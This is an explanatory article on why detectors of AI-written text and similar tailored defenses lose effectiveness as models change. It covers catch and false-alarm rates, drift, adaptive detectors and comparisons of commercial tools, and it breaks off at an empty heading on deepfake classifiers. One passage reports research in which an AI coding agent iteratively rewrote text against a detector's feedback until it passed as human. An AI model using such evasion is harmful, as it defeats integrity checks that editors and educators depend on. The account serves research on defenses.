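# Obsolescence of tailored defenses against rapidly changing AI capabilities

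## What tailored defenses are and how they go out of date

A tailored defense is a countermeasure against one specific threat or technique. Examples include programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, classifiers that look for deepfakes (images, video or audio that AI has fabricated or altered to pass as real), and software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A broad defense helps against many threats, including some that nobody has thought of yet. The difference matters when deciding what to fund, because new AI models appear every few months and a defense that depends on the quirks of today's models may stop working when the next ones arrive.

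The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) warns the public about criminals who pose as officials with text messages and AI-generated voices, and it recommends both tailored defenses and more general ones. It advises people to look for distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and a lag in the voice on a call. This advice is tailored to mistakes the criminals' tools make, so it works only as long as the tools keep making them. The FBI also advises people to find the official's number independently and call back, and to agree on a secret word with their family, which a caller with a flawless cloned voice still wouldn't know.

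*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws a similar contrast in economic terms. Detection is a flow, because monitors go stale and someone has to pay every period to keep them up to date with attackers. Removing what an attacker would exploit, for instance by revoking a credential or deleting a dangerous tool, is a stock, because the cost is paid once. The paper concludes that the faster AI advances, the more this kind of structural measure becomes the only effective one. That seems too strong as a general rule. A journal, for example, can't remove language models from the world the way a bank can delete a tool from its own systems, so it may end up considering a detector anyway.

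### Catch rates, false alarms and AUC

Most tailored defenses give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The catch rate is the share of real threats that the defense flags (also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 images, 100 of which are fake. If it flags 90 of the fakes, its catch rate is 90%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 genuine images, its false alarm rate is 5%, and two in three of its 135 flags are right. If the false alarm rate rises to 30% while the catch rate stays at 90%, the detector flags 270 genuine images along with the 90 fakes, and three in four flags are wrong. Anyone can raise a catch rate by lowering the threshold for flagging, and a program that flagged every image would have a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means almost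 nothing without the false alarm rate.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on how common fakes are. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Given 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half the essays came from AI, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The rarity of fakes can also change which of two detectors is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that combines several. The ensemble's false alarm rate was 9.4 times higher. Where 1% of images are fake, nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alerts would be false, compared with fewer than half of the single detector's.

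Researchers often report AUC instead, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 fakes and 900 genuine images above make 90,000 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means that the fake has the higher score in 81,000 of them. A detector with this AUC can still catch no fakes for a user who can tolerate only 45 false alarms. This happens if 90 of the genuine images score above every fake and the other 810 score below every fake.

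### Obsolete, or never any good

Obsolescence is the loss of a defense's usefulness because the threat, or the harmless material around it, has changed while the defense has not. A defense's service life is the time from deployment until its performance falls below what its user requires.

A defense that never worked is easy to mistake for one that has become obsolete. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, give an example of each. They had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Four publicly released detectors missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites, so they had never worked well on this material. A detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Meta's earlier models did become obsolete, going from catching over 99% of one version's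 rewrites to catching 3.8% of the next version's. To tell the two cases apart, a buyer has to test the defense at the time of purchase, on their own kind of material. Without that test, the buyer cannot know later whether an update would restore anything.

### Four routes to obsolescence

The most obvious cause is a new model. A detector learns what separates the AI output in its training data from genuine material, and those differences may not appear in a later model's output. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, recognized only 34% of the abstracts the researchers generated with the new model. Pangram reported 99.5% on the same model at the time, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their own prompt may explain the gap. Defenders can fix this kind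 of failure by updating the detector, since they can generate as many samples from the new model as they need. Pangram's May version did much better on GPT-5.4, and Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites when trained on the same model version that produced them. Until the update arrives, though, the defense is unreliable. Updates can also add false alarms. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model version and each with a false alarm rate of 1%, the detectors together flagged about 12% of the human abstracts.

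Opponents who adapt are harder to deal with because they target the detector itself. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...*, points out that a detection tool must be publicly available to be useful, but that this also helps people evade it. Ren and colleagues tested this by letting an AI coding agent see a detector's results and revise its instructions for rewriting text until the rewrites passed as human. The detector Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI text but only 27% of the rewrites. Retraining helps only until the opponent adapts again. In the third round of attacks and retraining, a conventional detector trained on the earlier rounds' rewrites caught only 49% of the new ones, although the agent needed more attempts to evade it. A detector that keeps re-estimating its boundary between human and AI text from the unlabeled texts people submit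 caught 99% in the same round. It relies on similarities among texts from the same tool, so it needs many of them to arrive together.

A detector can also go out of date when the harmless material changes. Ren and colleagues trained a detector of AI-written text on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones, up to 2020, all from before ChatGPT. Its false alarm rate rose from 14% to 27%. The starting rate was high partly because the detector judged single sentences. In principle an update fixes this too, but it requires recent text known to be human-written, which is becoming expensive to get. Text from before 2022 is dated, and anything newer may come from a model. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write under supervision, and they note that paid writing has its own peculiarities.

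*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes how phone cameras increasingly run generative AI on a picture before the owner sees it, so an image straight from the camera can contain invented detail. Retraining a detector on more data cannot settle whether such a picture is genuine, because someone has to decide what the detector is for. Schnell makes much the same point about essays, where "AI-written" might mean that a model supplied the ideas, the outline, the sentences or only the grammar corrections.

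Convergence is the one route that no update to the classifier repairs. If harmful and harmless items stop differing measurably, there is nothing left to learn. Schnell explains the limit with two lotteries, one that draws human texts and one that draws AI texts. Some texts can come out of either, and for those even an ideal detector can only bet on the likelier source. When both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the lotteries. Statisticians measure the separation, the opposite of overlap, by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical lotteries to 1 for lotteries with no text in common. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state the bound in a form a buyer can use:

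catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.1, no detector can catch more than 11% of the AI texts at a 1% false alarm rate, or achieve an AUC above about 0.6.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that detection remains possible as long as the two distributions differ at all, because several texts from the same source carry more evidence than one. The number of texts required grows with the inverse square of the distance between the distributions, so halving the distance means collecting four times as many. A platform that can read hundreds of posts from one account can use this approach, but it does little for an editor with a single abstract. Schnell suggests that the editor gather a different kind of evidence, such as a signed record of how the document was produced or a conversation with the author, but this means adopting a new defense. For text, at least,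 convergence is still more a future possibility than an explanation of past failures, since Ren and colleagues could separate human from AI abstracts almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, whenever they had the right training data.

### Slow decline, sudden collapse and failures nobody sees

Machine-learning researchers call a change in the data "drift", and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) distinguishes sudden drift, gradual drift and recurring drift, in which an old pattern comes back. Detectors suffer from all three. The change in human writing made them worse gradually, but new models can cause a sudden drop. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on a vendor's past versions, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 new versions, but only 26.6% and 3.8% for the other two. Good results before such a release would not have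 warned a buyer of the drop. Old threats can also return because people still use old models, and detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of the rewrites by GPT-4.

Age is therefore a poor guide to whether a defense still works. It is also a poor guide for models that nobody is trying to defeat. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of predictive model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flights and share prices, and found that quality degraded with time in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some models declined steadily, but one neural network predicted accurately for a year and then deteriorated sharply, with no break in the data to explain it. The 91% figure does not apply to detectors of fakes, which face a different kind of change, but detectors probably also decline in varied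 ways. Nakajima and Mizuno conclude that a user should count the model versions released since the last test, not the months.

Whether anyone notices the failure depends a good deal on which error grows. False alarms tend to come to light because the people accused complain and because users can measure them on material known to be harmless. Missed fakes are harder to notice because they look like genuine items. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured two detectors' false alarm rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but could not estimate the share of AI essays that the detectors missed, because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 old human abstracts but passed four in five of the newest model's rewrites as human. An editor who tested it only on old abstracts would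 have thought it nearly perfect.

Averages can also hide a decline. In some of the cases Vela and colleagues studied, the typical error stayed low while the spread between good and bad predictions widened. To notice missed fakes, a user has to plant some made with current models and count how many get through. Few users seem to do anything like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists DNA screening and media literacy programs among the measures that make societies more resilient to AI, but finds little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work.

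### Waiting, committing and renewing

The funding question comes partly from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Bernardi and colleagues argue that as capable models become cheaper to build, governments cannot rely only on controlling them. Societies also have to adapt, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Some measures make harmful use harder, some defend against it when it happens (such as tools for detecting AI content), and some repair the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring their effect, after which a measure should be expanded, changed or dropped. They add that the pace of AI makes this cycle unusually hard to run. It is harder to justify funding a detector if it goes out of date before anyone has finished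 measuring its effect.

A funder can respond to the obsolescence of tailored defenses in three ways. It can defer a commitment while keeping the option to make it later. It can commit once to a system that is supposed to last for years. Or it can make a small commitment, check how well the defense is working when the money runs out, and then renew it or stop.

The choice depends largely on how reversible the commitment is, meaning how much of its cost the funder could recover if the defense failed. Labeled samples from an abandoned model and a three-year license for a detector that stopped working in the fourth month both have little resale value. A monthly subscription is nearly reversible. Spending on trained staff, a routine for collecting samples, and the interface to a journal's submission system falls in between, because all three can be reused for the next version of the detector.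 Rules can also be hard to reverse. A university that has written a detector into its disciplinary code will find it harder to drop than one that only bought it.

Keeping a choice open has value when the funder will learn something in the meantime and could act on it. For example, a university could sign that three-year license today or decide after the next big model release, four months away. If it signs today and the release breaks the detector, it will have paid for more than two and a half years of little protection. If it waits, it can test the detector on the new model and buy only if the detector passes, but it will have no protection for those four months. Waiting has no such benefit if the university would sign whatever the test showed, or if the vendor will refund the license when performance drops, because then the new information saves it no money.

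A funder who waits for the uncertainty to clear may wait forever, because another release is always coming. Harm during the wait can also be irreversible; Bernardi and colleagues worry about risks that do permanent damage if they go unchecked even for a while. Small renewable commitments provide some protection now and still let the funder stop later. However, they tend to cost more per month, and the option to stop is useful only if somebody tests the defense against current models before each renewal.

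## How detectors of AI-written text have held up

Schools and publishers began looking for ways to recognize AI-written text soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI announced its own classifier on January 31, 2023, according to *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023). By OpenAI's figures, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if one essay in ten were AI-written, about three in four flagged essays would be the work of humans. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

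The classifier was already weak when OpenAI released it, so its withdrawal six months later is little evidence of how fast a good detector goes out of date.

None of the first detectors was very effective, according to Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024). Schnell recalls a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. People still cite these numbers against detection in general, but Schnell warns that they may not apply to current systems. They almost certainly don't apply to the best commercial products, which now flag very little human writing from before ChatGPT, though the amount of AI text they miss varies from test to test.

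### Two ways to build a detector

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects human text from before 2022, has language models write a counterpart to each piece, and trains a neural network to tell the two apart. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe running the trained network over more human text, having models write counterparts to the pieces it wrongly flagged, and training it again. Repeating this lowers the false alarm rate, because old human text is plentiful and the network trains on its own mistakes. But developers can't train the network on text from language models that don't exist yet.

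Probability-based detectors rely on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every word, given the words before it. If a text's *n* words have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity measures how unlikely the words of a text are according to a language model. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. AI-written text tends to score low because a model mostly picks words that models rate as likely. GPTZero, a commercial detector, looks at perplexity and how much it varies across the text. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for subjects that raise perplexity whoever writes about them. It uses two language models and divides the text's perplexity by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the same text are according to the other. Visokay, Pan and colleagues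 (2026) ran Binoculars on millions of web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

Binoculars needs no examples of any particular model's output, but it still appears to work less well on newer models. Nakajima and Mizuno tested it on rewritten scientific abstracts at a 1% false alarm rate. It caught 30.3% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but 0.5% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the detection rate fell from 26.5% for version 2.5 to 3.4% for version 3.8. Model age can't fully explain these results, because Binoculars also caught almost none of the rewrites by the older GPT-4. Still, a detector that never trained on AI text can evidently become less effective when models change their style, perhaps because their word choices become less predictable to the older models that do the scoring.

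### What a single release can do

Nakajima and Mizuno's main experiment is the most direct evidence on how trained detectors hold up over time. It used 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018, divided equally among four fields. The 23 model versions that rewrote them were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Fourteen came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points and then wrote a new abstract from them. Nakajima and Mizuno trained small neural networks to recognize the rewrites, and set each network's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate collection of human-written abstracts.

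They then varied which rewrites a detector had seen in training, to imitate different levels of maintenance:

| Rewrites used for training | Share of rewrites caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| The version being screened | Median 99.9%, lowest 97.4% |
| That version and the vendor's earlier versions | Median 99.3% |
| The vendor's earlier versions only | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
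| The vendor's first version in the study, with no updates | Frozen at GPT-4: at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version. Frozen at Qwen2.5: still 86% for Qwen3.8 |

The third row shows the usual situation of a journal or vendor in the weeks after a model's release. Most releases reduced detection only a little. Qwen3 and Llama 4 both had new architectures, yet detectors trained on their predecessors still caught 94.7% and 99.2% of the rewrites, respectively. The last row shows how much a buyer who never updates a detector depends on luck. A detector frozen at Qwen2.5 and used only against Qwen models would have worked fairly well for nearly two years, whereas one frozen at GPT-4 had become useless by GPT-5.

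A single detector trained on all 22 earlier versions, from all three vendors, still missed more than half of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so having only three earlier Meta models to learn from does not explain the collapse. The threshold does not explain it either. Even when Nakajima and Mizuno allowed a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors trained on past versions caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector that only counts words collapsed at the same two releases.

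The 99.9% catch rate in the top row is less robust. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 500 abstracts and two other rewrite requests, a detector trained on the current version had a median catch rate of 88.1% for one request and 75.9% for the other. With the original request, the rate was 97.3% at this scale. An update restores a detector only if the developer has enough samples, so a journal that asks a new model for a few hundred rewrites can't count on 99.9%.

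Ren and colleagues found similar unevenness with sentences from arXiv abstracts. Their detectors mostly caught over 89% of the output of the model they had trained on, but one trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the output of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detectors transferred better between similar models, such as those in Google's Gemini family.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried to find out what makes two versions similar in the relevant sense, and vocabulary turned out to predict it well. For each pair of versions they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies *P* and *Q* of the rewrites:

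JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ D(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two versions, then draws a random word from its rewrites. The formula gives the amount of information, in bits, that the word provides about which version it came from. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they share no words.

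Across the 253 pairs, the rank correlation between this distance and the catch rate was −0.85, and −0.80 after adjusting for release dates, vendors and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the only two versions at which detection collapsed, were also the two farthest in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. If vocabulary were unrelated to detection, the chance of that match among 20 releases would be 1 in 190. Still, two collapses are too few to establish a reliable cutoff above which a user should worry.

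Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the distance as an early warning, since it requires only a sample of the new model's rewrites. That seems right but less useful than it sounds, because anyone with such a sample can run the detector on it and measure the catch rate directly. The distance would help most when every check costs money, or when a developer wants to know whether old training data will cover a new model.

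### Covering old and new models together

Journals still receive manuscripts written with last year's models, so replacing the old detector with a new one isn't enough. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of older and newer models from the same vendor, and in 41 of them a detector built for the newer model missed most of the text the older model had rewritten. To cover every model version, a journal can keep one detector per version and flag whatever any of them flags, or train a single detector on rewrites from all the versions.

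When all the detectors were kept, they caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but the share of human abstracts falsely flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23. That share would have been about 21% if the detectors' errors were independent, so their false alarms partly overlapped. The single pooled detector flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of the rewrites across the versions. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though they were in its training data. Training it on 23 times as many rewrites didn't help.

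A better compromise than either is to give all 23 detectors one common threshold, chosen so that the whole set flags about 1% of human abstracts. When Nakajima and Mizuno did this, the set flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and had a median catch rate of 99.3%, though it still missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A user who accumulates detectors should therefore reset the threshold for the whole collection each time one is added. Resetting it means missing more text from the hardest model, but otherwise the collection would falsely accuse one honest author in eight.

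### Why the opponent has the advantage

Unlike developers releasing new models, people who disguise AI text are deliberately trying to evade detectors. Ren and colleagues treat this contest as a game in which the detector has to move first. The detector stays fixed until it is retrained, so the opponent can keep trying different texts until one passes.

Many boundaries perfectly separate the human and AI texts in a detector's training set, but only some of them still work once the AI text changes. The developer can't tell from a perfect score on the training data which kind the detector has learned.

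No choice of boundary helps, however, if AI text becomes indistinguishable from human text. The catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by no more than the total variation distance, because that distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources assign to any one collection of texts, and the texts a detector flags are such a collection. Ren and colleagues state the same limit in terms of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of human texts correctly passed:

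balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + total variation distance) / 2

With no distance between the two sources, this comes to 50%, the same as guessing.

The bound is at least as informative in reverse, when a detector's performance is used to work out how far apart AI and human text must be. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of its rewrites at a 1% false alarm rate, so the distance between those rewrites and human abstracts must be about 0.96 or more. Yet the detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the same rewrites. It failed because it had never learned to use the features that distinguish them from human abstracts, not because the two had converged. In each of the failures that Nakajima and Mizuno studied, there were still differences for a new detector to learn, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to renew one.

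Ren and colleagues' adaptive detector can respond to new ways of evading it, because it keeps learning from the texts that people submit. Those texts are unlabeled, but the developer also has a collection of texts known to be human-written. The detector looks for a boundary that keeps the known human texts on the human side and puts as few of the submitted texts there as possible. Ordinary human submissions resemble the known human texts, so they stay on the human side. If many of the AI-written submissions come from the same model or disguising tool, they resemble one another and end up together on the AI side.

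This approach caught 93.3% of the rewrites that cut Pangram's catch rate to 27%. In the last round of the contest, the adaptive detector caught 99% of AI sentences, but its balanced accuracy was 94.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one human sentence in ten. The conventional detector had a similar false alarm rate and caught only half of the AI sentences, so adaptation was clearly better. But neither detector was accurate enough for an editor to reject manuscripts based on its results. Pangram, which was tested on whole abstracts, wrongly flagged almost no human-written ones.

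### Drift in human writing

Human writing also moves away from a detector's training data, which can distort estimates of AI use. Ren and colleagues took a widely used word-frequency method trained on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, which almost no one could have written with a language model. It attributed 15.1% of the sentences to AI, up from 2.3% for the 2010 abstracts. An adaptive detector that learned from known AI text and unlabeled abstracts of the same year kept its false alarm rate at about 10% throughout, but it is worse at recognizing AI text.

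Something similar may already be happening to estimates for recent years. Ren and colleagues trained conventional detectors and an adaptive one on text from 2020, then applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The increase in AI use estimated by the conventional detectors was more than three times as large as the adaptive detector's estimate. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, which suggests that a large and varied training set can delay the problem for some years.

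It is hard to tell how accurate detectors are on text written after 2022, because whether a person or an AI wrote it is usually unknown. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared commercial detectors and found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original texts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Those flags could be false alarms, or many of the writers could have used AI. The near-zero false alarm rates that vendors advertise mostly apply to human writing from before ChatGPT, which is becoming increasingly dated.

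A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which verdicts count as AI use. On the old admissions essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, both GPTZero and Pangram had very low false alarm rates when only a plain "AI" verdict counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted, and GPTZero's rose tenfold when both "mixed" and less confident verdicts were included. The low rates for plain "AI" verdicts therefore don't apply to a university that investigates every "mixed" essay.

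### Commercial detectors under independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) provides the best-known favorable evidence. It tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one based on the language model RoBERTa on 1,992 human passages in six genres and counterparts from four then-current AI models. According to a Becker Friedman Institute research brief (2025), Pangram essentially never flagged human text or missed AI text on medium-length and long passages. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, Chicago Booth reports. The free detector wrongly flagged between 30% and 78% of human text, according to Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, and GPTZero missed about half of the AI text that had been run through a disguising tool.

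A test like this covers only the models available when it was run. About six months after Jabarian and Imas published their working paper, the release of GPT-5.4 cut Pangram's catch rate on Ren and colleagues' abstracts to 34%. Pangram updated its detector on May 13, 2026, about ten weeks after that release. Pangram (2026) acknowledged that text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and reported that detection had improved threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7. If these figures refer to the catch rate, the previous version caught at most a third of the GPT-5.5 Pro texts and less than a quarter of the Claude ones.

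The updated product then did very well in a test that Epoch AI, a research group, published in July 2026. Epoch used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from prompts of a few words. Pangram 3.3.2 caught all 297 and flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero missed two and also had no false alarms. Originality.ai missed one but wrongly flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction. Having no false alarms in 495 passages is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. The limit could be somewhat higher because each author contributed several passages.

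When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai missed 18%. Scientific writing was by far the hardest genre. The detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitated scientific passages, but none missed more than 5% of the imitated fiction. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages.

A team at the University of Florida came to a far more negative conclusion, that AI-text detectors are poorly suited to academic or other high-stakes decisions. The university's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes how Patrick Traynor and colleagues collected about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models produce versions of the same papers, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False alarm rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6% and miss rates from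 0.3% to 99.6%.

The ranges cover five products, two of which performed well, so the worst figures are mainly a reason to avoid the worst products. But even the best products became sharply less reliable after a trivial change to the AI text, which should worry their buyers. This fits the results from Epoch and from Ren and colleagues. Good commercial detectors catch people who make no effort to hide their use of AI, but they are much less dependable against people who try to hide it.

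Traynor also argues that without reliable detectors nobody can measure how much academic work is AI-generated. This doesn't quite follow, because known errors can be corrected for:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20% of papers and has a false alarm rate of 1%, a catch rate of 95% means that about 20% of the papers are AI-written. But if a new model has reduced the catch rate to 34% without anyone noticing, the true share is about 58%. The correction therefore works only with an up-to-date catch rate, and Traynor is right about this. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page, and estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but some of their evidence on catch rates came from models from around 2023.

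### How Pangram 3.3.2 could be both near-perfect and nearly useless

Pangram caught every simply prompted passage in Epoch's test, but the same version missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, depending on the model. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS has already used Pangram to screen one of its 2026 tracks, and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

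Ordinary obsolescence is part of the explanation. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a model that didn't exist until almost three months after that version's release on May 18, 2026. Epoch tested no Meta model and had locked its detector versions in June.

But that explains only the worst figure. The results imply that Pangram missed an average of about 30% of the rewrites from the other 22 versions, many of which had been available for a year or more. Its miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date. Pangram caught GPT-5's rewrites most often, although detectors trained on GPT-5's predecessors had done very badly on its text. The remaining misses seem to come more from a weakness on this kind of text than from the detector becoming outdated.

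The most important difference is probably the task. Epoch's models wrote whole passages from a few words. Nakajima and Mizuno's models rewrote human abstracts, keeping the content and most of the numbers and technical terms, so the substance of the text was still partly human. The rewrites were also shorter, at no more than about 250 words compared with Epoch's 500. Scientific subject matter may add to the difficulty, since Pangram missed 45.2% of the rewrites in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences. It can't explain the misses by itself, because Pangram caught all 99 of Epoch's simply prompted scientific passages.

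Differences in scoring can't explain the gap between the two results. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as caught even if Pangram called it only "AI-assisted", while Epoch counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. If both had used the same rule, the gap would have been at least as wide.

Ren and colleagues also had models rewrite scientific abstracts, but they found Pangram near-perfect on models older than GPT-5.4. Their abstracts came from a different source and they used fewer models, but it isn't obvious why either difference would change the result so much. A catch rate applies only to a particular combination of detector, model and task, and even a small change in the task can matter as much as a new model. A test on stories about lost dogs is therefore of very little use to a journal worried about authors who have AI rewrite their drafts.

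### Pangram 4 and the general-purpose models

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so buyers now get its successor. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) gives the new model a false alarm rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUC of 0.9916. The AUC presumably comes from a harder test or a different score, because a detector with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.996. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), the new model is six times larger than the old one, and the price rose two- to tenfold, depending on document length. The company says the new model also catches 98.83% of the text from 13 common disguising tools.

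Outside researchers have confirmed the low false alarm rate. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. But it caught only 70.8% of the non-English AI texts in a benchmark of 2023-era models. On RAID, a large English benchmark from about the same period, it missed 36% of the AI texts that Pangram's free detector had missed and 4% of those the free detector had caught. The free detector catches about 72% of RAID's AI texts, so Pangram 4 must miss roughly 13% overall, many times the miss rate the company reports. Those texts come from old models, and the results show again that a detector that does well on this year's models may not do well on earlier ones.

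The most recent results are for version 4.1 of Pangram's detector. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested it on documents from 24 public datasets. The detector caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human ones. One author works at Pangram, though the paper's main finding is unlikely to help the company's business.

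These results don't show whether Pangram has fixed its trouble with rewritten abstracts. Desai and colleagues had a category for human ideas in AI prose, which would include such abstracts, but they didn't score Pangram on it. They count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies a label only above a certain amount of editing. The disagreement is reasonable, but it leaves journals without a figure for how Pangram performs on rewritten abstracts, which may be the case they care about most.

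Documents that mix human and AI writing are also difficult for the new version, Pangram 4.1. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes informal trials in which it rated a 2024 article 93% human, although many of the article's passages openly came from ChatGPT. In another trial, unchanged sentences received a different verdict when the text around them changed. The paper doesn't present these trials as a measure of the error rate, but they show why a verdict on a single sentence is poor evidence against its writer.

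Specialized detectors may no longer be necessary, which could affect funders' decisions. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether a human or an AI had written each text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as the specialized detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents as AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate and cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. The leading general-purpose models were right about 77% to 81% of the time on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose. This category includes very light edits, so their accuracy on heavily rewritten texts may be higher.

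Progress in AI has so far helped detectors built this way. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. The AI companies pay for the improvements, and a user who has set up the prompt and a set of test documents can switch to a better model. But a detector that keeps the same model may become less accurate over time, like any other detector. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of news articles published after its release that Pangram had classified as human, compared with 0.01% of the older human documents. Either it was making more mistakes on recent writing, or it was detecting AI text that Pangram had missed.

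## How deepfake classifiers have held up

Deepfake classifiers, like detectors of AI-written text, tend to work very well on output from the tools in their training data and much worse on output from other tools. They also have to detect more kinds of fakes. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth to match new audio, and an avatar animates a single photograph. The newest video generators make the whole scene from a written description. A classifier trained on one technique can miss almost all fakes made with the others.

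### What a classifier learns

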